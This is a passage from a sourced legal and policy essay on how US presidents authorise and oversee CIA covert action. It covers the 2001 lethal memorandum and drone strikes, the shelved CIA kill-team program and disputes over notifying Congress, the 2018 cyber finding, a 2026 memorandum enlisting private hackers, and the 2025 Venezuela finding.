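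Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who had served in Clinton's State Department, asked who would see the evidence against a person before the CIA acted. Officials told Risen and Johnston that the evidence had to be clear and convincing and that the CIA consulted other counterterrorism agencies about the list. But PBS reported that the CIA kept its own list without input from the National Security Council or the Defense Department. The council had a separate list, which it reviewed at weekly meetings with the president and vice president. If both accounts are right, the CIA consulted other agencies but not the council, which normally reviews covert action for the president.

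### The strike in Yemen

In November 2002 a CIA Predator fired a missile at a car in a remote part of Yemen, killing Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi and five other people. The United States suspected al-Harethi of helping to plan the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. One of the others was an American citizen and suspected al Qaeda member. American officials later said that Bush did not have to approve the strike and that nobody had specifically consulted him about it, though they said he was well informed about the CIA's operations in general.

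A worldwide authority already covered Yemen, though it was far from the war in Afghanistan. Extending operations to a new country might still have called for a new memorandum under the 1993 directive, but the officials' account suggests they saw no need for one.

The 2001 memorandum let the CIA pursue one organization everywhere, but apparently did not cover other organizations. When the CIA planned to kill Imad Mughniyah, a commander of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, Bush had to sign a separate finding, according to a Washington Post report quoted by emptywheel (2015). Mughniyah died in a car bombing in Damascus in 2008. Bush's decision also shows that a president could still review an individual killing that existing authority did not cover.

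### From named commanders to patterns of behavior

The CIA's first drone strike in Pakistan killed Nek Mohammed, a Taliban commander, on 17 June 2004, according to Zenko (2014). Because he was not an al Qaeda leader, the CIA's lawyers may have treated him as part of an affiliated group, or another document may have authorized the strike.

The Los Angeles Times' *Infographic* (2015) published a count of the strikes by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) gives a second count, by the think tank New America.

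| Year | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 | – |
| 2005 | 3 | – |
| 2006 | 2 | – |
| 2007 | 5 | – |
| 2008 | 38 | – |
| 2009 | 54 | 54 |
| 2010 | 128 | 100 |
| 2011 | 75 | 72 |
| 2012 | 50 | 48 |
| 2013 | 27 | 26 |
| 2014 | 25 | 22 |
| 2015 | 7 (to 23 April) | 10 |
| 2016 | – | 3 (to 9 June) |

Both counts rely heavily on press reports from a region that few outsiders can visit, which may explain the gap in 2010. Both show a peak in 2010 followed by a long decline. The Bureau estimated at least 2,400 deaths over the whole period to April 2015, including at least 400 civilians. The CIA carried out every American drone strike in Pakistan until May 2016, according to Airwars' *Pakistan*.

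The jump in 2008 came as the CIA reportedly loosened its rules on targets. It had mostly looked for particular commanders, but now it could also fire at unidentified people who behaved like militants, for example by training at a camp or traveling in an armed convoy. Journalists called these attacks "signature strikes".

Panetta, who ran the CIA from 2009 to 2011, later defended drones as a way to reach senior al Qaeda leaders whom the United States could not capture. Zenko, in *What Leon Panetta's Memoir Says About Drone Strikes*, replied that leaders made up only 2.2 to 5 percent of the people killed. That share is hard to reconcile with a campaign aimed mainly at a short list of senior figures. It does not prove that the CIA failed to identify the others killed, since a strike on a leader can also kill guards and companions.

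A government lawyer could argue that signature strikes needed no new authority. The memorandum reportedly covered al Qaeda members who were not on the list, and the CIA had only changed how it decided who belonged to the group. As with detention, the CIA put more people at risk by accepting weaker evidence, without any change to the memorandum.

The stricter 1993 directive, if it was still in force, would seem to have required a new memorandum for an increase from five strikes to 38 in a year. Nobody outside the government knows whether Bush signed one.

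### The plan for CIA teams

On 23 June 2009 CIA officials first told Panetta, who had been director for four months, about a secret plan to send small teams to capture or kill al Qaeda leaders at close range. According to Ignatius, in *Behind the CIA's assassination program*, Panetta asked whether Congress knew about the program and whether it had been valuable, and the answer to both questions was no. He cancelled the program and briefed the two intelligence committees the next day.

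The idea dated from the weeks after 11 September, when some officials wanted teams like those Israel had used after the attack on its athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics. One former official told Gorman Bush and Cheney had not supported such an operation and that the discussions faded after about six months. It is unclear whether this was the start of the plan Panetta stopped or a separate effort.

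Tenet ended the program in 2004, but his successors revived it, according to Fox News. Two former intelligence officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA hired Blackwater for kill program, sources say* that the CIA gave the program a new code name and outsourced it to Blackwater, a private security company. Blackwater received millions of dollars for training and weapons. A retired officer said that using a contractor gave the agency "more protection in case something went wrong".

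In spring 2008 senior CIA leaders decided to narrow the effort and to brief Congress if preparations reached a critical stage. Around that time they also discussed sending teams to test whether they could enter hostile territory unnoticed and track targets, according to Miller's *Program targeted al-Qaida leaders*. When officials finally told Panetta about the program, they were proposing to move it into what the Washington Post called a "somewhat more operational phase".

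The teams never killed anyone, and a former officer in the program told Time that the CIA had not picked any targets. But an official told Ignatius about an embarrassing incident in which an operation went wrong. If that is true, the program had at some point gone beyond planning.

### Whether the plan needed fresh notice

Former officials argued that the CIA had only been developing the ability to do what the 2001 authority already directed, and that Congress had long known about that authority. The Bush administration said it had stayed silent because Congress had already given the CIA broad authority after the attacks and the agency had never carried out the program, according to ABA Journal's *Legal Strategy Backed a Secret CIA Program to Kill Al-Qaida Leaders*. Pete Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee, said the CIA had spent closer to $1 million than $50 million. Other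 Republicans on the committee thought the plan had not gone far enough to clearly require notice.

Senator Dianne Feinstein said the committees "were kept in the dark" and that the law was very clear. She also said Panetta had told them that Cheney ordered the CIA to withhold the information. Senator Russ Feingold wanted whoever gave that order to be held accountable. Panetta thought the CIA had been wrong not to tell Congress.

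The CIA was probably right that the 2001 authority covered the plan. If officers could kill an al Qaeda leader with a missile, they could presumably use a gun, unless the unreleased text limited the means. But under section 503(d), the committees were entitled to notice of any significant new program that relied on the finding, even if they already knew about the finding itself.

The better argument for not telling Congress was that the program was still only an idea. In October 2009 Robert Litt, the general counsel to the director of national intelligence, made a version of this argument in a hearing published as the House Intelligence Committee's *Congressional Notification* (2009). He said that agencies did not have to brief Congress every time someone had an idea or explored one, and that an activity counted as "anticipated" only once there was some commitment to carry it out.

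Five days earlier, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Legal Perspectives on Congressional Notification* (2009), Representative Anna Eshoo had objected that some people were treating activities as exempt if they were not "operational", a word that does not appear in the statute. Representative Adam Schiff then pressed Litt on what would trigger notice before an operation began. Litt agreed that significant spending probably would, and that concrete preparations could, even if nobody had decided to go ahead.

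Several other tests from the two hearings point toward notice:

- A 2006 policy for all the intelligence agencies treated direction or approval by the president, vice president or national security adviser as evidence that an activity was significant. Cheney's reported order was about secrecy and did not necessarily mean that he approved the plan, but it suggests that the plan had his attention.
- Frederick Schwarz, the Church Committee's former chief counsel, said that an activity is almost by definition significant if the executive branch tries to confine the decision to a tiny group.
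- L. Britt Snider, the CIA's former inspector general, would have exempted ideas that had not yet won management's approval or recognition. The CIA's leaders had discussed this one several times and revived it after Tenet stopped it.

On the public evidence, the Blackwater contract is the strongest reason to think the CIA should have told Congress earlier. The agency had gone beyond exploring an idea by hiring a company, buying weapons and paying for training. Hoekstra's low estimate of the disputed cost weakens the case somewhat, but the program's purpose was to kill people in other countries. If the contract did not require notice, the June 2009 proposal to begin a more operational phase probably did, and Panetta gave notice before that phase began.

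Litt would not say that the CIA had broken the law. He called significance a matter of judgment and noted that Panetta and Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, had both said they might have briefed Congress earlier. Snider wanted the head of each agency to make that judgment and be accountable for it. Panetta could not have made it until his staff told him about the program.

The House Intelligence Committee investigated and adopted a report in November 2010. According to the committee's *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010), it examined 16 cases under three administrations in which agencies did not give Congress complete, timely and accurate information. The report is classified, so its findings on the CIA teams remain secret. The chairman, Silvestre Reyes, said only that certain people had fallen short of the agencies' own standards in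 several cases.

The committee had been blunter about an earlier failure to disclose another "significant covert action activity." In a report on the 2008 intelligence authorization bill, it called that failure a violation of the National Security Act, according to FAS's *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*. The agency involved said the omission was inadvertent. The act sets no penalty for such failures, although Snider recalled that the CIA had disciplined employees over a case involving Guatemala in the 1990s.

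Panetta did not rule out building something similar later. An intelligence official told Miller that in that case the CIA would brief Congress earlier, but did not suggest that the president would have to sign anything new.

### Obama keeps the authority and adds rules

Obama's officials reviewed the covert programs they had inherited, and he kept the authority to kill. According to Airwars, there were more drone strikes in his first year than in Bush's entire presidency. It counts 563 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia during Obama's two terms and 57 during Bush's. The military carried out some of these strikes, so not all of them rested on the CIA's memorandum.

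Some individual killings got separate review under Obama. Anwar al-Awlaki, an al Qaeda preacher in Yemen, was an American citizen. The 2001 order reportedly made no exception for citizens, but the national security staff formally approved the effort to kill or capture him. In a memoir passage quoted in *Panetta on Decision To Kill Anwar Al-Awlaki with Drone Strike* (Blackman, 2014), Panetta says he told the leaders of the intelligence committees the same day. A president can therefore still review a sensitive case under an old authority, but has to choose to do so.

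During the 2012 election campaign, Obama's officials worried about leaving the drone program to Mitt Romney, his Republican opponent, without formal standards, so they began writing some. The work slowed after Obama won, but on 23 May 2013 he announced new rules for strikes and captures outside recognized war zones. For a strike, the target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials needed near certainty that the strike would not kill or injure civilians.

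The evidence that the rules saved lives is mixed. New America's lowest estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan fell from 49 in 2011 to four in 2012, before Obama announced the rules. In Yemen, the estimates fell later, from 17 deaths in 25 strikes in 2013 to none in 24 strikes in 2015. The rules may have helped there, but better intelligence or different targets could also explain the change. Other trackers also count more civilian deaths.

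### How later presidents changed the rules

President Trump began loosening the rules soon after he took office in 2017. In March his administration reportedly exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from Obama's limits, according to a Bureau of Investigative Journalism article on Informed Comment (2018). Trump also restored the CIA's role in lethal strikes, according to the Stimson Center. He then replaced Obama's rules with his own, which let lower-level officials decide on strikes.

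Under looser rules, strikes increased in Yemen and Somalia but fell in Pakistan. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) counts 48 strikes in Pakistan under Bush, 353 under Obama and 13 under Trump, with none recorded since mid-2018. The CIA still had the authority to kill there, but used it less and then apparently stopped.

In October 2022 President Biden largely returned to Obama's approach. The president again had to approve adding a suspected terrorist to the target list, according to the Associated Press' *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use* (2022). Outside Iraq and Syria, officials again needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (Kokotakis, 2023).

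These rules restricted how officials used their authority but did not revoke it. No president has announced the end of the CIA's lethal powers under the 2001 memorandum. If those powers remain in force, a president can lift a predecessor's limits without widening the memorandum or making a new case for the original authority, because the memorandum already allows what the limits ruled out. Section 503(d) might not require notice to Congress either, unless the looser rules led to a significant undertaking.

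Defenders of this arrangement can say that each president made a choice. Obama kept the power after a review, and voters in 2016, 2020 and 2024 could consider how each candidate might use it. But the public had little information about the rules. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Statement on President Biden’s New Rules on Drone Strikes and Lethal Force* (2022) recounts that the government released redacted versions of Obama's and Trump's rules only after the ACLU and the New York Times sued. Obama's were released in 2016, about three years after they took effect, and Trump's in 2021, after he had left office.

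On 30 January 2025, ten days after returning to office, Trump rescinded Biden's rules for American strikes on terrorist targets and restored those from his first term. The restored rules were still in force when the White House described the change in its *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The report lists military action in 2025 in Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Somalia, Syria, Yemen, the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. It covers only the armed forces and gives no count of CIA strikes.

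## The 2018 finding on CIA cyber operations

In 2018 President Trump signed a finding that gave the CIA broad authority to secretly attack foreign computer networks. Zach Dorfman, Kim Zetter, Jenna McLaughlin and Sean Naylor revealed it in a Yahoo News story on 15 July 2020. Dorfman summarized their reporting the same day in Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020). Their sources, former officials, said the CIA had wanted these powers since the George W. Bush administration.

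The Nicaragua and counterterrorism findings were loosely worded, but each had one policy goal. The 2018 finding instead authorized a method, covert action in cyberspace, against several governments. World Politics Review's *Don’t Rush to Judge the CIA’s Covert Cyber Offensive* describes the usual finding as having a broad objective, such as keeping Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons, while the White House still approves specific operations. The 2001 memorandum had already removed White House approval of individual operations, and the cyber finding apparently also lacked a single broad objective.

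### Faster approval and looser limits

The CIA could already hack to collect intelligence. The new powers covered hacking for other purposes, such as damaging an adversary's infrastructure or publishing a rival intelligence service's secrets.

Until 2018 the CIA had to take each proposed cyber operation through the National Security Council, as the law professor Robert Chesney explained in *The CIA, Covert Action and Operations in Cyberspace* (2020). Under Obama, officials could discuss a proposal for months or years. After Trump signed the finding, the CIA decided on many proposals itself, without taking them to the council. A proposal could go "from idea to approval in weeks", one former official said. Another said that Trump wanted to push decisions down to "the lowest possible denominator".

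Executive Order 12333 still required the National Security Council to advise on each proposed covert action, but officials could treat a new hack as part of the covert action Trump had already approved.

The finding also reportedly loosened limits on three kinds of target:

- **Banks.** Earlier administrations had refused to let the CIA wipe or publish hacked banking data, because a foreign government might retaliate against American banks. Treasury officials had objected most strongly.
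- **Suspected front organizations.** The CIA could more easily attack a media organization, charity or religious institution that it believed was secretly working for a hostile intelligence service. It had previously needed strong proof.
- **Critical infrastructure.** The finding removed or weakened a ban on operations that might damage facilities such as petrochemical plants. Chesney doubted that it gave the CIA a free hand. It might only have let the agency place tools inside a network in advance, for use if the adversary attacked American infrastructure first.

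In the case of banks, the council's review gave Treasury a chance to object to a proposal before anyone acted. If the CIA approves an operation internally, it may still consult Treasury, but nothing in the reporting suggests that it has to.

As with detention and drone strikes, the CIA could reach more targets by accepting weaker evidence. A charity it wrongly attacked might never learn who had destroyed its records, so such mistakes could easily go uncorrected.

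The finding named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It potentially covered other countries and groups too, but the Yahoo story did not explain what would bring them within its scope.

### The operations and the evidence for them

The CIA had carried out at least a dozen operations under the finding by July 2020, according to the Yahoo report as summarized in *Covert Action and Cyber Operations*, a supplement to a law school casebook. World Politics Review described strikes on targets linked to Russia's Federal Security Service and Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Former officials said the agency had put stolen Russian and Iranian data online, much as Russian intelligence did with Democratic Party emails in 2016. Some operations had physical effects, though the Yahoo report did not say any of these involved civilian critical infrastructure.

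Iran received the most attention. The CIA disrupted Iranian infrastructure throughout Trump's term, but it relied partly on a broad reading of older authorities, so the 2018 finding does not account for all of those attacks.

This evidence is limited because it comes from unnamed former officials, some of whom disliked the change. Outsiders cannot compare their description with the text of the finding or check the count of a dozen. The Yahoo story hinted that the CIA was behind two data leaks but, as Chesney noted, did not quite say so. Nobody had disputed the report a week later, but that means little because the government seldom comments on covert action.

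The account of faster approval is more convincing than the account of any single operation because it matches a policy the administration had officially acknowledged. That policy, also adopted in 2018, reduced other departments' review of military hacking to speed up approval.

Neither the Yahoo report nor the commentary on it shows whether later presidents kept the finding. Under the statute, it would remain in force until a president withdrew it, unless the 1993 automatic cancellation rule still applied.

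### Whether the old process was too slow

Chesney thought the long waits strongly suggested a need for change. The administration believed heavy screening had sometimes made the United States act too slowly and sometimes prevented it from acting. This argument is serious in the case of cyber operations because they often depend on a software flaw or a stolen password that may stop working at any time, so a year's delay can have the same effect as a refusal.

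Some former officials also saw the finding as part of a "natural evolution" in American policy and thought a Democratic president would have granted many of the same powers. The CIA's requests went back to the Bush years, which supports this view. The parallel change in military policy also supports it, although the same president made that change.

The argument about speed does not explain the whole finding. Senior officials had long discussed attacks on banks and had always rejected them. One former official said that "cooler heads had always prevailed". The finding reversed that decision, but a faster process might also have rejected the attacks. Trump could also have kept the council's review of each operation and given it a deadline.

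Chesney pointed out that the story identified no notable failures or abuses and did not allege anything illegal. That counts only modestly in the finding's favor, since the operations had been running for only two years and the government was trying to hide them.

### A method in place of an objective

The statute requires a covert action to support "identifiable" foreign policy objectives. The word "identifiable" excludes few objectives, but a finding that allowed the CIA to hack four countries without giving a purpose would not meet this requirement, because hacking is only a means to an objective.

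*Covert Action and Cyber Operations* asks how Congress could oversee the CIA's operations if the finding identified neither an enemy nor a set of objectives. The finding does seem to have identified enemies, since the reporting named four countries and the supplement itself lists three of them. Without the text, it is harder to know whether the finding set objectives, but one sentence about deterring attacks on American elections and computer networks could satisfy the statute. The CIA's lawyers know the statute well, so the text Trump signed probably included such a sentence. If it did, the finding was probably valid.

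A sentence like that would do little to guide later decisions. According to the former officials, Trump wanted economic and covert pressure to bring Iran to negotiate. Some of his senior national security officials wanted to weaken the Iranian government and hoped it might collapse. An attack on Iranian infrastructure could serve either aim. If the finding had been limited to obtaining a nuclear agreement, someone would have had to ask whether it covered operations meant to bring down the government, as Inman and Gregg asked about support for Pastora in 1982. Under a finding focused on hacking, the CIA could carry out such an attack while officials still disagreed about its purpose.

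The statute also requires the president to determine that the action is necessary. The president can weigh the threat, the alternatives and the likely damage when a finding covers an operation against one factory, but can determine little more than that hacking will sometimes be needed when it covers hacking in general against four governments.

Basing a finding on a method changes when the president has to amend it. Suppose the missile factory described earlier were in Iran. The CIA could hack the factory's network and plant a fault in its guidance-testing equipment, but it might need new authority to pay an engineer to plant the same fault by hand, because bribery is not hacking. Yet it could switch from hacking missile factories to hacking banks or a foreign AI system without changing its method. If the finding also stated its objectives loosely, switching targets would not change its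 scope.

The limit on means still has some value. As far as has been reported, the finding did not authorize the CIA to detain people or kill them with drones, so in that respect it was much narrower than the 2001 memorandum.

### Secret military hacking without a finding

The armed forces can often carry out the same kind of attack without a finding, because the covert action statute exempts "traditional military activities". Until 2018, though, it was doubtful whether these included breaking into a Russian network in peacetime when the Pentagon never intended to acknowledge the operation.

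Congress removed the doubt in August 2018 by providing in *10 U.S.C. § 394* that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity" for the purposes of the covert action statute. The section also affirms that the armed forces may operate in cyberspace short of hostilities and in places where there is no fighting, including to prepare for later operations, deter hostilities or conduct information operations. The conference report, *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), describes a Senate version that would have allowed operations in anticipation of malicious cyber activity as well as in response to it.

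Another part of the law approved in advance "proportional" military responses to cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, the same four countries that the CIA's finding reportedly named. Because of this advance approval, Lawfare described the provision as possibly a small authorization for the use of force.

Trump also loosened the executive branch's own rules in 2018. Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 had set up a thorough process for departments to check that their cyber operations did not interfere with one another. Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which was supposed to let military commanders operate more freely, according to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026). The memorandum allowed the president to delegate approval to the defense secretary,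 so a secret military hack might need neither a finding nor the president's approval. Later policies may have changed these terms.

The military route also leads to different committees in Congress. The armed services committees oversee traditional military activities, however secret, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The defense secretary must brief them each quarter on the previous quarter's offensive operations, the authorities used and any legal problems, according to Lawfare's *New Authorities for Military Cyber Operations and Surveillance, Including TMA?* The law also requires written notice within 48 hours of some sensitive operations. A finding, by contrast, normally goes to the intelligence committees before the action begins.

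A president can therefore avoid the covert action rules by giving a hacking operation to the military instead of the CIA. The exemption applies only if the operation is really a military one, so the CIA could not escape the finding requirement just by having a military officer sign off. But if the military's Cyber Command and the CIA can both disable the same server, whether the president has to make any formal determination may depend on which of them carries out the operation.

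The casebook supplement also raises the question of how the CIA and the military would avoid interfering with each other's operations. Because both sent fewer operations through the National Security Council, officials had fewer chances to notice that a planned CIA attack would expose a military operation in the same network, or the reverse.

### The August 2026 memorandum on private companies

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that brings private companies into government hacking. At least on its published text, it is not a covert action finding, because the president does not determine that a covert action is necessary to support foreign policy objectives. The memorandum places the program within the lawful operations of federal law enforcement, and the White House's fact sheet, *President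 Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), likewise describes it as empowering law enforcement.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) that the memorandum created no new authorities. The memorandum's legal basis seems to be an exemption in the main federal law against hacking for lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a company working for such an agency.

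The program allows vetted American companies to break into the computers of foreign criminal groups to watch the groups and to disrupt or destroy their systems. Its two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. Neither the president nor the National Security Council has to see the operations. The memorandum has no end date.

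The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. Cooper and Chertoff noticed that the text does not state whether anyone else may approve one.

The possible targets include any foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against the government, Americans or American interests, unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or works wholly under one's direction. Officials must assume that a group has no such tie unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* interprets these rules as forbidding attacks on groups associated with states, while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* interprets them as allowing attacks on groups that receive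 state support. The second reading fits the text better, since a group can take a government's money without working wholly under its direction.

Bailey also found no clear limit on what counts as a crime. When someone asked whether the program could be used to spy on foreign groups trying to influence American politics, he could not rule it out, though he hoped existing law would forbid it.

Some operations could come close to covert action. Disabling a ransomware gang's servers to protect its victims probably would not qualify, because the aim is to stop a crime, not to influence conditions abroad. Attacking a gang to pressure the government that shelters it might qualify if the United States also meant to hide its role. The law enforcement exemption might not apply, because it covers only "traditional" law enforcement. Agencies that have disrupted criminal networks in the past have usually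 had a court's authorization or worked with foreign partners. A secret attack by a contractor with neither would be hard to call traditional, and the president would then probably need to sign a finding.

The memorandum has a classified annex, which guides how officials choose targets and avoid disrupting other agencies' work. Trump may have signed a separate finding, but the published memorandum contains no evidence of one.

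It requires the directors to report on the program to two White House officials within 180 days and then every year, but does not require any reports to Congress. CSIS considered the program's legal authority unsettled and urged the White House to work out with congressional leaders which committees would oversee it. The homeland security, justice and intelligence committees could all claim part of that oversight.

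The directors had until 11 October to issue operating procedures. Four days after that deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still preparing the program and had not decided how to pay the companies or protect them.

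## The 2025 finding on Venezuela

On 15 October 2025 the New York Times reported that President Trump had secretly authorized the CIA to carry out covert action in Venezuela, including lethal operations. Trump confirmed the authorization the same day. NBC News called this an "extraordinary and unprecedented" acknowledgment from a president, according to The Week's *Why is Trump’s alleged strike on Venezuela shrouded in so much secrecy?* On 3 January 2026 American troops captured Venezuela's authoritarian president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to stand trial.

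### What the finding reportedly allows

The text of the finding is still secret. According to the Times report, *Trump administration authorizes covert CIA action in Venezuela*, the finding let the CIA carry out lethal operations in Venezuela and a range of other operations in the Caribbean. The agency could act against Maduro or his government on its own or alongside a larger military operation. Its older authority in Latin America let it share intelligence and help governments pursue drug cartels, but not carry out lethal operations itself. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, the possible targets also included drug traffickers.

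This finding looks fairly narrow on only one of the six dimensions of breadth, place, at least beside the worldwide memorandum of 2001. It allows a wide range of means, though a finding cannot override federal law. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA paramilitary officer, went too far when he said in BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action* that a finding sets out its own parameters but that "there really isn't any limitations". The reporting does not cover who approves individual operations or when the authority ends.

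The finding's objective is the hardest part to determine. Trump said he made the finding because Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and because drugs were arriving from there by sea. When a reporter asked whether the CIA could remove Maduro, he called it a "ridiculous question". Yet officials had privately told the Times that the goal was to drive Maduro from power. In January 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Cuba stated that Trump had "authorized operations to remove Venezuela's Nicolas Maduro from power", though this may refer only to the raid.

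The difference matters legally because, if the finding named only drugs and migration, an operation to topple Maduro arguably needed a new one. The CIA's lawyers could have replied that removing him would reduce trafficking, much as Reagan's officials described a war on the Sandinistas as a way to stop arms shipments. But The Intercept's *CIA Was Behind Venezuela Drone Strike, Source Says* (2025) recounts that American intelligence agencies had concluded that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with Tren de Aragua, the Venezuelan gang at the center of the administration's case. If the finding did name Maduro's removal, the CIA had clear authority and Trump's public explanation left out the main purpose.

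### From boat strikes to the capture of Maduro

| Date | Operation | Who carried it out | What Congress heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 September 2025 | Strikes on suspected drug boats | Armed forces, openly | A written report two days after the first strike |
| 24 December 2025 | Drone strike on a Venezuelan dock | The CIA, according to unnamed officials | Not public |
| 3 January 2026 | Raid to capture Maduro | Armed forces, openly, with CIA intelligence | A short notice after the raid |
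| 28 March 2026 | Car bombing near Mexico City | CIA officers helped, according to CNN's sources; the CIA denies the report | Not public |

The military campaign began before the finding became public. The first boat strike killed 11 people, according to Just Security's *Timeline of Vessel Strikes and Related Actions* (2025). On 2 October Trump notified several congressional committees that the United States was in an armed conflict with cartels he had labeled terrorist organizations. By the time of the raid, American forces had destroyed 35 boats and killed at least 115 people. The administration announced these attacks, so they did not require a finding.

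The CIA reportedly made the first known American attack on Venezuelan soil on 24 December. A drone hit a dock where officials believed Tren de Aragua stored drugs, and nobody died, according to WLRN's *CIA conducted drone strike on port in Venezuela* (2025). It is unclear whether the CIA owned the drone or borrowed it from the military.

The raid on 3 January was far larger. More than 200 special operations troops took part, supported by about 150 aircraft, according to CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*. The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) reports that the CIA had kept a team in Venezuela since August and tracked Maduro with stealth drones and a human source who could get close to him. This CIA work was spying, which does not require a finding.

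The cyberoperation during the raid is harder to classify because the government has not explained who carried it out. People briefed on the raid told the Times that it briefly cut power to parts of Caracas. If the military's Cyber Command was responsible, the 2018 law on military hacking would make a finding unnecessary. If it was the CIA, the agency could have relied on the October finding or called the blackout routine support for an open military operation. *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, publicly credited the agency's hackers with a "flawless intelligence picture", but that describes spying and does not explain the blackout.

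The operation that actually removed Maduro therefore probably did not depend on the finding, because the United States never meant to hide its role.

### The dispute over notice to Congress

In early November, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, gave lawmakers a classified briefing hours before the Senate rejected a resolution to block an attack on Venezuela. Two people who attended the briefing said Rubio told them the United States lacked legal authority to invade and oust Maduro, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that when he asked whether the military buildup would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory, Rubio said no.

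After the raid, Rubio said he and other officials had been planning it for months. Representative Gregory Meeks said Rubio had "absolutely lied to Congress". In a statement that day, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said Rubio had repeatedly denied any intention to force regime change. Rubio replied that lawmakers had asked about an invasion, and that the raid was a law enforcement operation that needed military help. That might answer a question about an invasion, but not Smith's question, because American aircraft attacked Venezuela's air defenses.

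The eight congressional leaders who are told about the most sensitive covert actions received no briefing before the raid, according to ABC News sources cited in The Pulse of NH's *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*. Trump said that "Congress has a tendency to leak", while Rubio said the raid had depended on conditions that "had to be met night after night", as Newsday reported. Those conditions explain why Rubio could not give the leaders a date, but not why he could not tell them of Trump's approval, which came several days before the raid. Rubio did alert the same group before the 2026 attack on Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*.

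Republicans mostly defended the decision not to tell Congress in advance. Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, compared the raid to an FBI arrest, which nobody reports to Congress beforehand. Senator Susan Collins, who had voted against the November resolution, said Congress should have heard earlier. Himes complained of "zero outreach" to him while Cotton was in "regular contact" with the administration, according to MEAWW's *Rep Jim Himes claims Trump ignored Congress in Venezuela operation*. If that contact covered operations under the finding, Himes had a strong complaint, since the covert action statute gives both parties the same right to notice.

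The administration can argue that the statute's notice rules did not apply to the raid, because it was an open military operation. It cannot easily argue this for the dock strike. Even if the October finding already allowed the strike, a first attack inside Venezuela looks like a significant undertaking, given the risk of deaths and serious diplomatic harm. It is not publicly known whether the intelligence committees received written notice beforehand. Associated Press' *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025) suggested that Trump might have chosen the CIA because lawmakers would scrutinize its strike less than a military one. That is plausible, but the report gave no direct evidence of his motive.

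### The administration's legal case

The Justice Department has published a legal defense of the raid but not of the finding. Its Office of Legal Counsel completed the opinion, *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), on 23 December. The department released a heavily redacted copy on 13 January (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*).

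A federal court had indicted Maduro in 2020, and the lawyers argued that the president has inherent constitutional power to authorize law enforcement. The House Republican Policy Committee repeated that point in its own memo. The lawyers also argued that the raid would be too limited to count as "war in the constitutional sense", which only Congress can declare. In a passage quoted by KEYT, they left the final judgment to Trump, writing that he "could reasonably make the determinations necessary" to order the raid.

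Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* found much in the opinion that weakens the case. The lawyers acknowledged that intelligence agencies had trouble corroborating reports that Maduro personally directed drug trafficking, and that commanders had not called his actions a direct or imminent threat to American forces. They also relied on two earlier opinions that, read together, undercut their conclusion. In 1994 the office approved sending troops to Haiti partly because no bombardment would come first, and in 2011 it approved bombing Libya partly because no ground invasion would follow. This objection is serious because the Venezuela raid combined bombardment with ground troops.

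The administration also relied on its power to label groups as terrorists. In November 2025 the State Department designated the Cartel de los Soles, which some experts consider an informal network of corrupt officers rather than a cartel. Officials said the designation opened "new options" for military action, while critics replied that the law on designations does not explicitly authorize any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela and U.S. Military Strikes* (2025). Senator Jeanne Shaheen supported a crackdown on the cartels but objected that Trump was moving toward open conflict with "no transparency, oversight or apparent guardrails".

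### Cartels in Mexico and pressure on Cuba

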